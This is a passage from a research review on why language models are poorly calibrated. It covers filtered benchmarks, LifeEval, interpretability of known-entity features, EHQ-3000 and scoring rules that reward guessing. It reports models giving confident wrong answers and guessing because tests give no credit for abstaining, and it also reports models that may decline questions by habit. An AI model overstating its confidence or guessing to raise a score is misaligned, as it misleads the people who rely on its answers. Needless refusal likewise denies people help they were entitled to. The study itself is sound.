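The selection objection is stronger for tests that keep only the questions models get wrong. A well-known example is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of expert-level academic questions that contributors first tested on leading models. Models gave each answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. All of them had low accuracy, and according to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), most had calibration errors above 70%. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes this to models "failing to recognize when questions exceed their capabilities".

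Filtering the questions could produce much of this result even with a well-calibrated model. Suppose such a model answers 1,000 questions, each with 80% confidence, and gets 200 wrong. If the test's author keeps only those 200, the model's confidence on the finished test is still 80%, but its accuracy is zero.

A second model that took no part in the filtering does better, but how much better depends on how many mistakes it shares with the first. If the second model is also calibrated at 80% and its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it gets 80% of the kept questions right and shows no overconfidence. If it gets only 40% right because it shares many of the first model's misconceptions, it looks overconfident by 40 points. Models trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, so calibration error on a filtered test reflects both the model's misjudgment and the author's choice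 of questions.

Errors in the answer key can have the same effect. A model that is right and 90% sure looks 90 points overconfident if the key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions in the exam and measured the accuracy and calibration error of eight later models on both versions. Comparing the two sets of results can show how much of the calibration error comes from the test.

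Even so, a model can still be well calibrated on filtered questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model that got every answer wrong would have no calibration error if it gave each one 0% confidence. The exam's questions are visibly specialised, and a model could lower its confidence in response. High calibration error on this exam is good evidence that models don't lower their confidence enough on such questions, but it doesn't show much about how miscalibrated they are on questions people ordinarily ask.

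### Subtracting accuracy from confidence

Juslin and colleagues also argued that much of the hard-easy effect comes from arithmetic. Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so any error in measuring accuracy shifts measured overconfidence by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose a model's true accuracy and its confidence are both 75% in each of four subjects, but a short test measures accuracy as 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. Measured overconfidence is then −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, so the model appears underconfident on easier subjects and overconfident on harder ones, even though the subjects are equally difficult and it is well calibrated on all of them.

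The remedy is to measure each subject's difficulty on one half of the questions and overconfidence on the other half. Juslin and colleagues did this with 17 sets of results from their own laboratory. They also corrected for the ends of the confidence scale, where errors can go only one way because a person who is certain can't report more than 100%. Without corrections, overconfidence rose by 0.63 points for each point that accuracy fell. Either correction alone reduced this to about 0.4, and both together reduced it to 0.20, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With both corrections, b in the equation above rose from 0.37 to 0.80. The reviewers warned that errors could build up when the corrections are combined, so the final figure is uncertain.

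Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out the general condition. Across a series of tests, with r the correlation between confidence and accuracy and s their standard deviations,

$$b = r\,\frac{s_C}{s_A}$$

A hard-easy effect appears whenever the slope of confidence on accuracy is below 1. The slope is the correlation r multiplied by the ratio of confidence's standard deviation to accuracy's. Since r can't exceed 1, the effect appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. Even a judge who gives exactly the right probability for every question will almost always show the effect across tests of limited length, because chance makes accuracy vary while confidence stays at the correct probability. Merkle concluded that how people arrive at their confidence can't be inferred from the presence of the effect.

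This problem is often smaller for language models because researchers can ask so many questions. If a model's true accuracy is 75%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 4.3 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.1 with 1,500. But a test with thousands of questions may have only a few dozen in some subjects, and the least accurate of those subjects tend to look overconfident partly by chance. If the measurement avoids these errors, the size of b is more informative than the existence of a hard-easy effect.

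### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues designed a test, LifeEval, that avoids most of them. They tell a model that an American of a given sex has reached a given age, and ask it to guess the person's age at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. All 11 models gave usable answers to 751 of the 808 questions.

The researchers didn't need to wait for anyone to die, because life tables from the US Social Security Administration give the true probability. Let $q_i$ be the chance that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. If the person has reached age g and the model guesses age k, the probability that the guess is within r years is

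$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=g}^{i-1}(1-q_j)$$

where $S_i$ is the chance of surviving from age g to age i. The difficulty of a question is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve.

The subtraction objection doesn't apply to this design. Accuracy on each question is a calculated probability, so luck in a small sample of answers can't make a set look harder than it is. Difficulty depends only on the question, not on how the models performed. The selection objection has little force here either, since the questions cover combinations of age, sex and range, and nobody chose them for having surprising answers.

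When the guess had to be within one year, mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From these two points,

$$b = \frac{80.5 - 34.2}{92.0 - 9.6} \approx 0.56, \qquad a \approx 28.8, \qquad A^{*} = \frac{28.8}{1-0.56} \approx 66\%$$

The models' confidence changed only a little over half as much as it should have. They were overconfident when their true probability of being correct was below about 66% and underconfident when it was higher. The limits of the probability scale may account for some of the 25-point error on the hardest questions, since a model with a 10% chance of being correct can overestimate that chance by up to 90 points but underestimate it by at most 10.

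The models differ greatly, which the average does not show. The slope in this table is the increase in overconfidence for each point of difficulty. A slope of 0 is ideal, and a slope of 1 means that confidence hardly responds to difficulty. The last column gives the share of replies that clearly used figures from the life tables.

| Model | Type | True probability | Mean confidence | Slope | Used tables |
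|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.053 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 53.8% | 53.4% | 0.092 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.180 | 0.1% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 54.2% | 54.1% | 0.189 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 53.8% | 63.6% | 0.192 | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.327 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 54.5% | 59.8% | 0.604 | 0.0% |
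| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.782 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.874 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.941 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.996 | 0.0% |

The mean slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Because nearly all the models guessed ages almost as well as the tables allow (the best possible score was 56.8%), b is roughly 1 minus the slope, or 0.83 for reasoning models and 0.27 for chat models. The two groups' answers were almost equally good, so the difference in slope comes from how the models judged those answers.

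Some reasoning models may have remembered the tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check every reply for signs of this, which were common in DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (last column). Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never used the tables and still had slopes far below those of most chat models. On the replies with no sign of the tables, the chat models' mean slope was 0.728, practically unchanged.

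*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 more recent models on 200 private questions, also found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration. But newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

LifeEval is strong evidence that a shallow slope exists in some models, but its slope and crossover don't carry over to other tasks. Michael and colleagues also gave the models true-or-false trivia, on which the 11 models averaged 82% accuracy. The LifeEval line predicts underconfidence of about 7 points at that level, but the models were overconfident by about 10. They averaged 59% accuracy with 84% confidence on logic puzzles from the law school admission test, and 94% accuracy with 82% confidence on reading questions from the SAT, a college admission test. They were slightly more confident on the puzzles, even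 though they were wrong far more often. Difficulty alone can't produce that reversal if b is positive, so the kind of task must matter as well.

The LifeEval line also doesn't account for the results on Humanity's Last Exam. At 5% accuracy, confidence on that line is about 32%, which is 27 points of overconfidence. The calibration error on the exam is above 70%, and although it is measured somewhat differently, it is much too large for difficulty to explain at that slope. Either confidence responds far less to difficulty on academic questions, or the filtering accounts for a good part of the error.

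### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The same equation can describe differences between people or models as well as between sets of questions. In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on tests of logic, grammar and humour overestimated themselves the most. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice their mistakes. Critics replied that much of the pattern would appear if self-estimates were only loosely related to scores and most people thought they were better than average. Either way, the least skilled people don't usually rate themselves above the most skilled. Their estimates are too high mainly because self-estimates drop much less than scores do between the most skilled people and the least.

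In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) looked for this pattern by giving four models 6,000 questions each from four standard tests. Kimi K2 was right 23.3% of the time, with mean confidence of 95.7%. The other three were right 71% to 81% of the time, with confidence between 86% and 99.5%. They conclude that weaker models are more overconfident, as the Dunning-Kruger effect predicts.

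The evidence for this is weak. It depends almost entirely on Kimi K2, which scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that replies were cut short or that the scoring program misread them. The published spread of Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence also suggests errors in the data, because it is larger than its average confidence allows on a scale from 0 to 100. The other three models don't consistently follow the pattern either, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was both less accurate and less overconfident than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

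Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence averaged 99.9% on both MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and the trivia test TriviaQA, although its accuracy was 82.1% on MMLU and 60.3% on TriviaQA. Its overconfidence rose from 18 to 40 points because accuracy fell and confidence did not, which is the case where b equals zero. However, the same model's confidence tracked difficulty almost perfectly on LifeEval, so a low b is not a fixed trait of a model.

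### Asking for confidence before the answer

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared models with people more directly. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B nine sets of multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, at high-school, college and expert level, and compared the results with Moore and Healy's human data. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard sets and underconfident on some easy ones, but their confidence responded even less to difficulty than people's did. The comparison is approximate because Xu and colleagues could not obtain the questions that the human participants had answered.

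In *GRACE* (2025), people and models answered the same questions, with clues that made each one gradually easier. The best human teams were more accurate than the models and better calibrated, even as the difficulty changed. Using the same questions for both makes the choice of questions a less likely explanation for the difference, although questions written for human competitions may suit people better.

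Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it. Their method, answer-free confidence estimation, asks the model how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, then requests the answers in a separate prompt. Averaged over the nine sets, the method reduced Llama's ECE from 27.0 to 14.5 points. The gains came on hard questions, such as expert chemistry, where GPT-4o's ECE fell from 48.5 to 16.1 points and its accuracy was 35% to 38%. Llama's ECE rose from 1.4 to 17.1 points on college biology, where it answered 90% of questions correctly.

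The method made GPT-4o's confidence more sensitive to difficulty, so it followed accuracy more closely. In the equation, this is a higher b. Llama's and Claude's confidence remained fairly flat and mainly became lower, which mostly reduced a. Lower confidence helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones.

Separating the estimate from the answers seems to matter more to the method's success than asking for a count. When Xu and colleagues asked models for a count after they had answered, the models remained far more overconfident. Llama's ECE on expert chemistry was 47.2 points, compared with 22.2 when the estimate came first. Asking for a count may also help, since the students in Konstanz were overconfident about single answers to the general-knowledge questions but were off by only about one on average when asked how many of the 50 they had got right.

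The most striking results came from GPT-4o's answers to two sets of 100 questions without multiple-choice options. One set was sampled from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. The other was sampled from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that OpenAI collected partly because they were hard for GPT-4.

| GPT-4o | Natural Questions: accuracy | Natural Questions: confidence | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: confidence |
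|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given with the answer | 74% | 77% | 31% | 87% |
| Confidence given before the answer | 74% | 75% | 36% | 25% |

With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o was more confident on the set where it did much worse, so b was about −0.2. With the estimate first, b was about 1.3, and the model was underconfident on SimpleQA by 11 points. Two samples of this size can't give a precise slope, and SimpleQA is open to the selection objection. But both rows used the same model, test sets and filtering method. GPT-4o evidently had information about how hard the SimpleQA questions were, but the ordinary prompt did not elicit it.

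Stated confidence also responds to factors unrelated to difficulty. When Xu and colleagues told the models to answer as an expert or as a layperson, confidence rose or fell to match the role while accuracy stayed much the same. Such influences weaken the link between confidence and accuracy, much like the random errors that Erev and colleagues described.

How much a better prompt can help depends on how well a model can judge difficulty. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam. The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked how often they solved them. Adding a red herring hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

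In LifeEval, the wording of each question indicates its difficulty. The phrase "within 1 year" gives a model enough information to lower its confidence, and the better reasoning models did so. Most factual questions lack such wording. A question about where an obscure official was born differs from one about where a president was born only in the name, so a model can adjust its confidence only if the name triggers some sign that it has little information about that person.

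## The view that thin training data hides what a model does not know

The second explanation for uneven calibration is that a model's internal signal that it lacks an answer is least reliable when the training data contain only a little about the subject. The model registers a name that never appears in the data as unfamiliar, and it usually gets a fact right if that fact appears hundreds of times. Between these extremes, it has seen enough to recognise a name but too little to have learned the detail in question.

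A town might appear in thousands of training documents, only one of which names its mayor in 1890. The model would be familiar with the town but would have had almost no chance to learn the mayor's name. Unlike the difficulty view, the thin-data view predicts that a model will be more overconfident about unknown details of familiar things than about things it has hardly seen, even when it is equally accurate on both.

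### Rare facts and wrong answers

Early research linked rarity to lower accuracy but did not examine confidence. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mention the entities in both a question and its answer. Accuracy rose with this count across several question sets, training corpora and models of up to 176 billion parameters. They reported both correlational and causal evidence for the link, and estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the data. Mallen and colleagues reported a similar link in 2023, according to *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025).

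A model can have low accuracy on rare facts without being overconfident, so Ni and colleagues also measured confidence. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and five open models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and took the average token probability of each answer as its confidence. They used Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, measuring an entity's popularity by the number of language editions that cover it and the association between two entities by the number of articles that mention both.

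The wrong answers followed patterns. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, roughly 40% to 70% of them named something more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% named something more closely associated with the subject of the question, such as a film's producer instead of its director. Even among wrong answers, confidence tended to rise with association. The correlation for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs, but it was lower for the other models and was close to zero on basketball players, whose names seldom appear in the same article as their birthplace. A wrong answer, like a right one, can therefore get a high probability because the training text often mentions it alongside the subject.

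Ni and colleagues also tested whether popularity carries information that token probability lacks. They trained a small network to predict whether an answer was right. Given only the model's confidence, the network cut ECE from 0.356 to 0.052 but left AUROC at 0.84. Adding the association count barely changed ECE but raised AUROC to 0.88, so the count helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. The models could estimate popularity only roughly. The network correctly classified 77.1% of answers as right or wrong without popularity figures, 79.0% with the models' own estimates, and 83.7% with figures from Wikipedia. These are correlations in fairly old models, but they suggest that models often estimate poorly how well documented a fact is.

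Stated confidence can be even less responsive. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) is a study of models that recommend products. As the items users wanted became rarer, the share of recommendations that existed in Amazon's catalogue fell from 52.1% to 28.2% for a Mistral model and from 50.0% to 40.0% for a Claude model. Mean confidence barely changed for either model, and ECE on the rarest items reached 0.588 and 0.349 respectively.

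Flat confidence would also fit the difficulty view, with a slope of zero. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) comes closer to separating the two views because it sorts multiple-choice answers by the popularity of the option the model chose. Confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59, while accuracy was 45% when models chose obscure options and 3% when they chose famous ones. When the right answer was "none of the above", models picked it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time. But 3% is far worse than guessing, so the famous options were probably decoys in most of the questions. The study shows that a familiar name can mislead a model, but not how often this happens on questions people ordinarily ask.

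Other evidence suggests that models do detect obscurity. *TailNLG* (2026) found higher perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, for obscure entities than for well-known ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested models on 200 entities at each of three levels of popularity, measuring the share of known facts about an entity that a model produced (recall) and the share of its statements that were true (precision). GPT-5.4's recall was 24% on the least popular entities and 39% on the most popular, but its precision rose only from 76% to 79%. It said less about obscure entities, but what it said was nearly as reliable. DeepSeek V3.2 was less selective, with precision of 51% on the least popular entities and 63% on the most popular. This kind of test lets a model leave out what it doesn't know, whereas a question about the mayor in 1890 requires one particular fact.

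### Why facts seen only once matter

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect false statements where data are thin. The argument concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule determines, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives another example, the publication year of *The Shining*. A model can learn that year only from text that states it. Arithmetic is different, because a model that has learned the rules can work out sums it has never seen.

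Suppose the training data consist of a million randomly drawn posts, each truthfully reporting one lunch. Some lunches appear in several posts, but 300,000 posts report a lunch that no other post mentions.

If one post is removed at random, the chance that its lunch appears nowhere else in the data is 300,000 in a million, or 30%. A new post from the same source is in almost the same position as the removed one, so about 30% of new posts should report lunches missing from the training data. The number of facts seen exactly once therefore indicates how much remains unseen. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

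Lunches in the training data make up only about 70% of new posts, so a good predictor of new posts should give the remaining 30% of its probability to lunches that aren't in the data. If it gave 100% to the lunches in the data, it would overestimate how often they appear.

But the model can't distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from those that didn't. If there are a million true lunches and a trillion plausible false ones, nearly all of that 30% goes to false ones. So about 30% of the posts the model generates are false, even though every post in its training data was true.

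Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound makes this precise. With probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

$$H \ge M - C - \frac{300F}{W} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where H is the rate of false statements, M is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of documents n, C is the model's miscalibration, F is the number of true facts and W is the number of plausible falsehoods. For a perfectly calibrated model in the example, the bound is

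$$H \ge 0.30 - 0 - 0.0003 - 0.007 \approx 0.293$$

The bound depends on the simplifying assumptions that each document contains at most one such fact, that the model writes without a prompt, and that no unseen statement is far more likely than average.

The argument can explain differences between subjects because the share of facts seen once varies between them. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of everyday posts report something unique, in which case a calibrated model would make up about half of the posts it wrote. Titles of books and articles usually appear more than once, because publication lists and citations repeat them. Models have often invented titles anyway, but Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for it and suggest limits on what a model can store as one possible cause. Very recent publications may be an exception because other documents haven't had time to cite them,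 and recent facts in general can at first be as thinly documented as obscure ones.

However, "calibrated" here means that the model produces statements about as often as they occur in real text, not that it is right as often as its confidence implies. In the lunch example, the model gives each unseen lunch a probability of less than one in a trillion. Under Kalai and Vempala's argument, the model could still flag such statements as doubtful, and they regard evidence that models can often detect their own fabrications as consistent with their result. They explain why a text predictor makes false statements about thinly documented matters, but not why an assistant would be sure of them.

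The inequality also allows a model to make fewer false statements when C is larger, because a larger C lowers the bound. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested this by shifting a model's probability towards facts it had learned well, which reduced its false statements. An assistant that declines to answer avoids the bound in a similar way, since it no longer produces statements in the proportions of ordinary text, but to decline selectively it needs to detect which facts it lacks.

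### A default response that familiar names switch off

Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, have looked for that signal directly. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts.

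Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. The name "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature. The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

These features affect whether the model declines to answer. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the feature could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Removing the feature's influence made the model decline much less often, and strengthening the known-entity feature led it to invent details about a made-up player. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter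 Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues had found the features in the base models, so pretraining seems to create the signal, and post-training seems to connect it to the decision to decline.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested it with a name it didn't recognise, Michael Batkin. When they used the model as a plain text predictor, it completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball", but when they asked it the same thing as an assistant, it replied that it could find no definite record of such a person.

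The model appears to decline to answer by default. A group of features that promotes declining is active whenever someone asks it a question, and an unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin makes these features more active. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates known-entity features, which suppress the default and let the model answer "basketball" when asked which sport he plays. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-entity features during the same question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

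The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested detail is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors and a less familiar name. The known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline. Recognising Karpathy's name had apparently switched off the default refusal, even though the model could not produce a suitable paper.

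This is the best evidence for how thin data could produce overconfidence, but it rests on a few selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and activating the unknown-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues tested many more entities, but they discarded those between known and unknown, where the thin-data view predicts the most overconfidence.

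*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) measured familiarity and knowledge separately in the Polish Bielik models. The models' internal activity distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98 at every model size. But the number of familiar athletes about whom the model was reliable rose with model size, from 0 to 19 out of 42. A model can therefore recognise names well even when it knows little about the people.

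Familiar fragments of a name may be enough to weaken the default. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) recombined words from the names of real species and medicines into names of things that don't exist. They also had language models invent businesses, events and products. GPT-4o treated 65.9% of the recombined names as real but only 18.7% of the invented ones, and the other 12 models showed a difference in the same direction. The difference could also arise because there are so many real species and medicines that an unfamiliar one is plausible.

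How readily a model declines to answer also depends on its developer. Bang and colleagues asked questions based on Wikipedia articles and measured each article's obscurity by how central it was in the network of links between pages. Llama 3.1 405B declined 56.8% of the questions. It declined more often on the most obscure articles, and its error rate on the questions it answered stayed fairly steady across levels of obscurity. GPT-4o declined only 4.1% and made more errors on obscure articles. Both models were presumably trained on Wikipedia, so post-training probably explains more of this contrast than differences in pretraining data do.

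### Obscure facts compared with invented names

If partial familiarity is the problem, models should respond worse to questions about obscure true facts than to questions about invented names. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) compare the two in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. Their test, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions of each of four kinds, and they analysed the replies of 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude 5 Sonnet.

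The score, called the Epistemic Honesty Quotient, combines three measures:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,R + 0.45\,(1 - W) + 0.25\,(1 - \text{ECE})$$

R is the share of replies that abstain or hedge, W is the share that give a wrong answer without qualification, and ECE compares stated confidence with accuracy on unqualified answers only. A higher score is better.

| Kind of question | Mean score | Unqualified correct answers |
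|---|---|---|
| A value deleted from a supplied document | 0.679 | Impossible |
| Invented people, places, works and concepts | Between 0.395 and 0.679 | Impossible |
| Events after the training data end | Between 0.395 and 0.679 | 4.8% |
| Obscure true facts | 0.395 | 23.6% |

Obscure facts had the lowest mean score, as the thin-data view predicts. The means for invented names and later events lie between those of the other two kinds, and probably average about 0.57, since the overall mean was 0.55 and the four kinds are equal in number. Models varied most on invented names, with scores from 0.106 to 0.932, so some of them evidently have no effective default of declining to answer.

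The low score on obscure facts is partly due to the formula. Abstaining scores 0.75 on the first two terms, while a correct unqualified answer scores only 0.45. If the models had abstained on the 23.6% of obscure questions they answered correctly, those terms would have raised the mean by about 0.07 to about 0.47, which is closer to the other categories but probably still below them.

Models that did well on invented names also tended to do well on events after the cutoff and obscure facts, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95. Performance on documents with a value deleted showed no clear relationship with any of these. A single familiarity signal that some models use better than others would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how often models decline. Şenol and colleagues could rule out blanket refusal only for the document questions, where models held back on 96.6% of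 the versions with the value deleted and answered 99.2% correctly when it was restored. They had no matching questions about real, well-known people or events before the cutoff, so the caution of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which abstained or hedged on 86% of the test, could reflect either good recognition of its limits or a habit of declining.

Şenol and colleagues also excluded reasoning from the test by rejecting any reply for which the provider reported reasoning tokens. The scores therefore describe models that answer immediately, which isn't how people use many of the strongest ones. Reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval, but the wording of those questions indicated their difficulty. Reasoning may help less when the model lacks the fact it needs. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tested stated confidence on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure entities, and found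 an average ECE of 0.71 for reasoning models and 0.59 for ordinary instruction-following ones. These averages come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they are no evidence that it solves the problem.

Labelling errors make the differences between models look larger than they are. A program with fixed rules sorted the replies into abstentions, hedged answers, correct unqualified answers and wrong unqualified answers. Two people then labelled a sample of 560 replies without seeing the program's decisions. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The program's kappa against the final human labels was only 0.41 for the four categories and 0.67 for the simpler distinction between answering and holding back.

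The program was especially poor at recognising hedged answers. It understated the share of replies that abstained or hedged by about 14 percentage points on average, but by less for Claude models. The published range of overall scores, from 0.31 for GPT-4o mini to 0.81 for Claude 5 Sonnet, is therefore probably too wide. Claude models still took the top four places when humans labelled the replies. If models hedge more on obscure facts than on invented names, the same errors would also have made the score for obscure facts too low.

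### Missing knowledge and unused signals

Thin training data explains confident errors on obscure facts better than it explains those on common facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by two small models and measured where each model ranked the right answer among possible tokens. On the more obscure facts in PopQA, the median rank was 42 for Mistral-7B and 16 for Qwen-8B, and in 35% of Mistral's errors the right answer was not among the top 100. On TriviaQA, the right answer fell outside the top 100 in fewer than 8.3% of errors. The models had probably never learned many of the obscure answers, but they ranked the common ones higher even when they got them wrong.

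Models can also get a question wrong even when they have the knowledge to answer it. *HACK* (2025) treats these errors separately and produces them with methods such as adding typos to a prompt or telling the model to adopt a persona. More training data on the subject would not necessarily prevent them.

Even on obscure questions, a model's internal activity can contain more information about its reliability than its stated confidence does. *Calibration Is Not Enough* also tested P(IK), short for "probability that I know", a method that trains a predictor of whether the model will answer correctly. On PopQA, it had an AUROC of 0.82 for instruction-following models and 0.86 for reasoning models, compared with 0.65 and 0.68 for stated confidence. Its ECE was 0.08 for both groups, though training on answers marked right or wrong gives it an advantage on that measure. Thin training data can explain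 why a model lacks an answer and why a familiar name weakens its internal signal that it doesn't know, but not why its stated confidence reflects so little of the signal that remains. Training that rewards guessing is a more likely cause of that mismatch.

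## The view that training and grading reward guessing

The third explanation is that models sound sure when they aren't because developers train and select them using scores that favour guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Answers that vary between attempts are a sign of low confidence, but the model answered every time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues revised the argument for *Nature* in 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

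### When guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it should get 64 right and 36 wrong. Whether that beats abstaining on the 40 questions depends on the penalty for a wrong answer:

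| Penalty per wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 9 | −260 | 60 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and charging t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. Since abstaining scores zero, the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

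With t at 0.5, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 40% chance loses 0.2. With t at 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right now loses 1 point on average by answering, and one with a 95% chance gains 0.5. India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, both large standardised exams, used penalties of this kind.

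Few tests of language models give credit for answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined ten popular tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave none. The exception, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still score an abstention below an answer judged fair despite containing a falsehood. Giving no credit for abstaining can make a model that guesses look better than one that abstains. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

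Kalai and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. To reduce errors, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the prompt, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have reason to reject it. When the prompt stated the credit for abstaining, the method improved the score at every threshold. At a threshold of zero, where abstaining earns nothing, they had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

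The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, which correspond to thresholds of 75% and 90%, Kalai and colleagues found that all four scored below zero without the error-reducing method. With R right answers, E wrong ones and a penalty of L, the score R − LE is negative exactly when

$$\frac{R}{R+E} < \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

So each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer at the first threshold, and fewer than 90% at the second. The models may have misjudged their chances or failed to apply the rule, a failure Moon found to be common in small models.

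The experiment shows that scoring rules can favour or penalise a method that reduces errors. It doesn't show that accuracy scores caused the models to guess, since nobody trained the same model under two scoring rules. GPT-5-mini's frequent abstentions suggest that a developer can accept lower accuracy to reduce errors.

Guessing is also different from overconfidence. A student can guess on an exam while knowing that the answer is a guess, and a model could likewise answer every question while stating 10% confidence in some of its answers. Grading can explain why models rarely abstain, but explaining their overconfidence requires a closer look at post-training.

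### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. It plots token probability against accuracy on part of MMLU. The base model's points lie close to the line of perfect calibration, and the post-trained model's lie much further away. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams.

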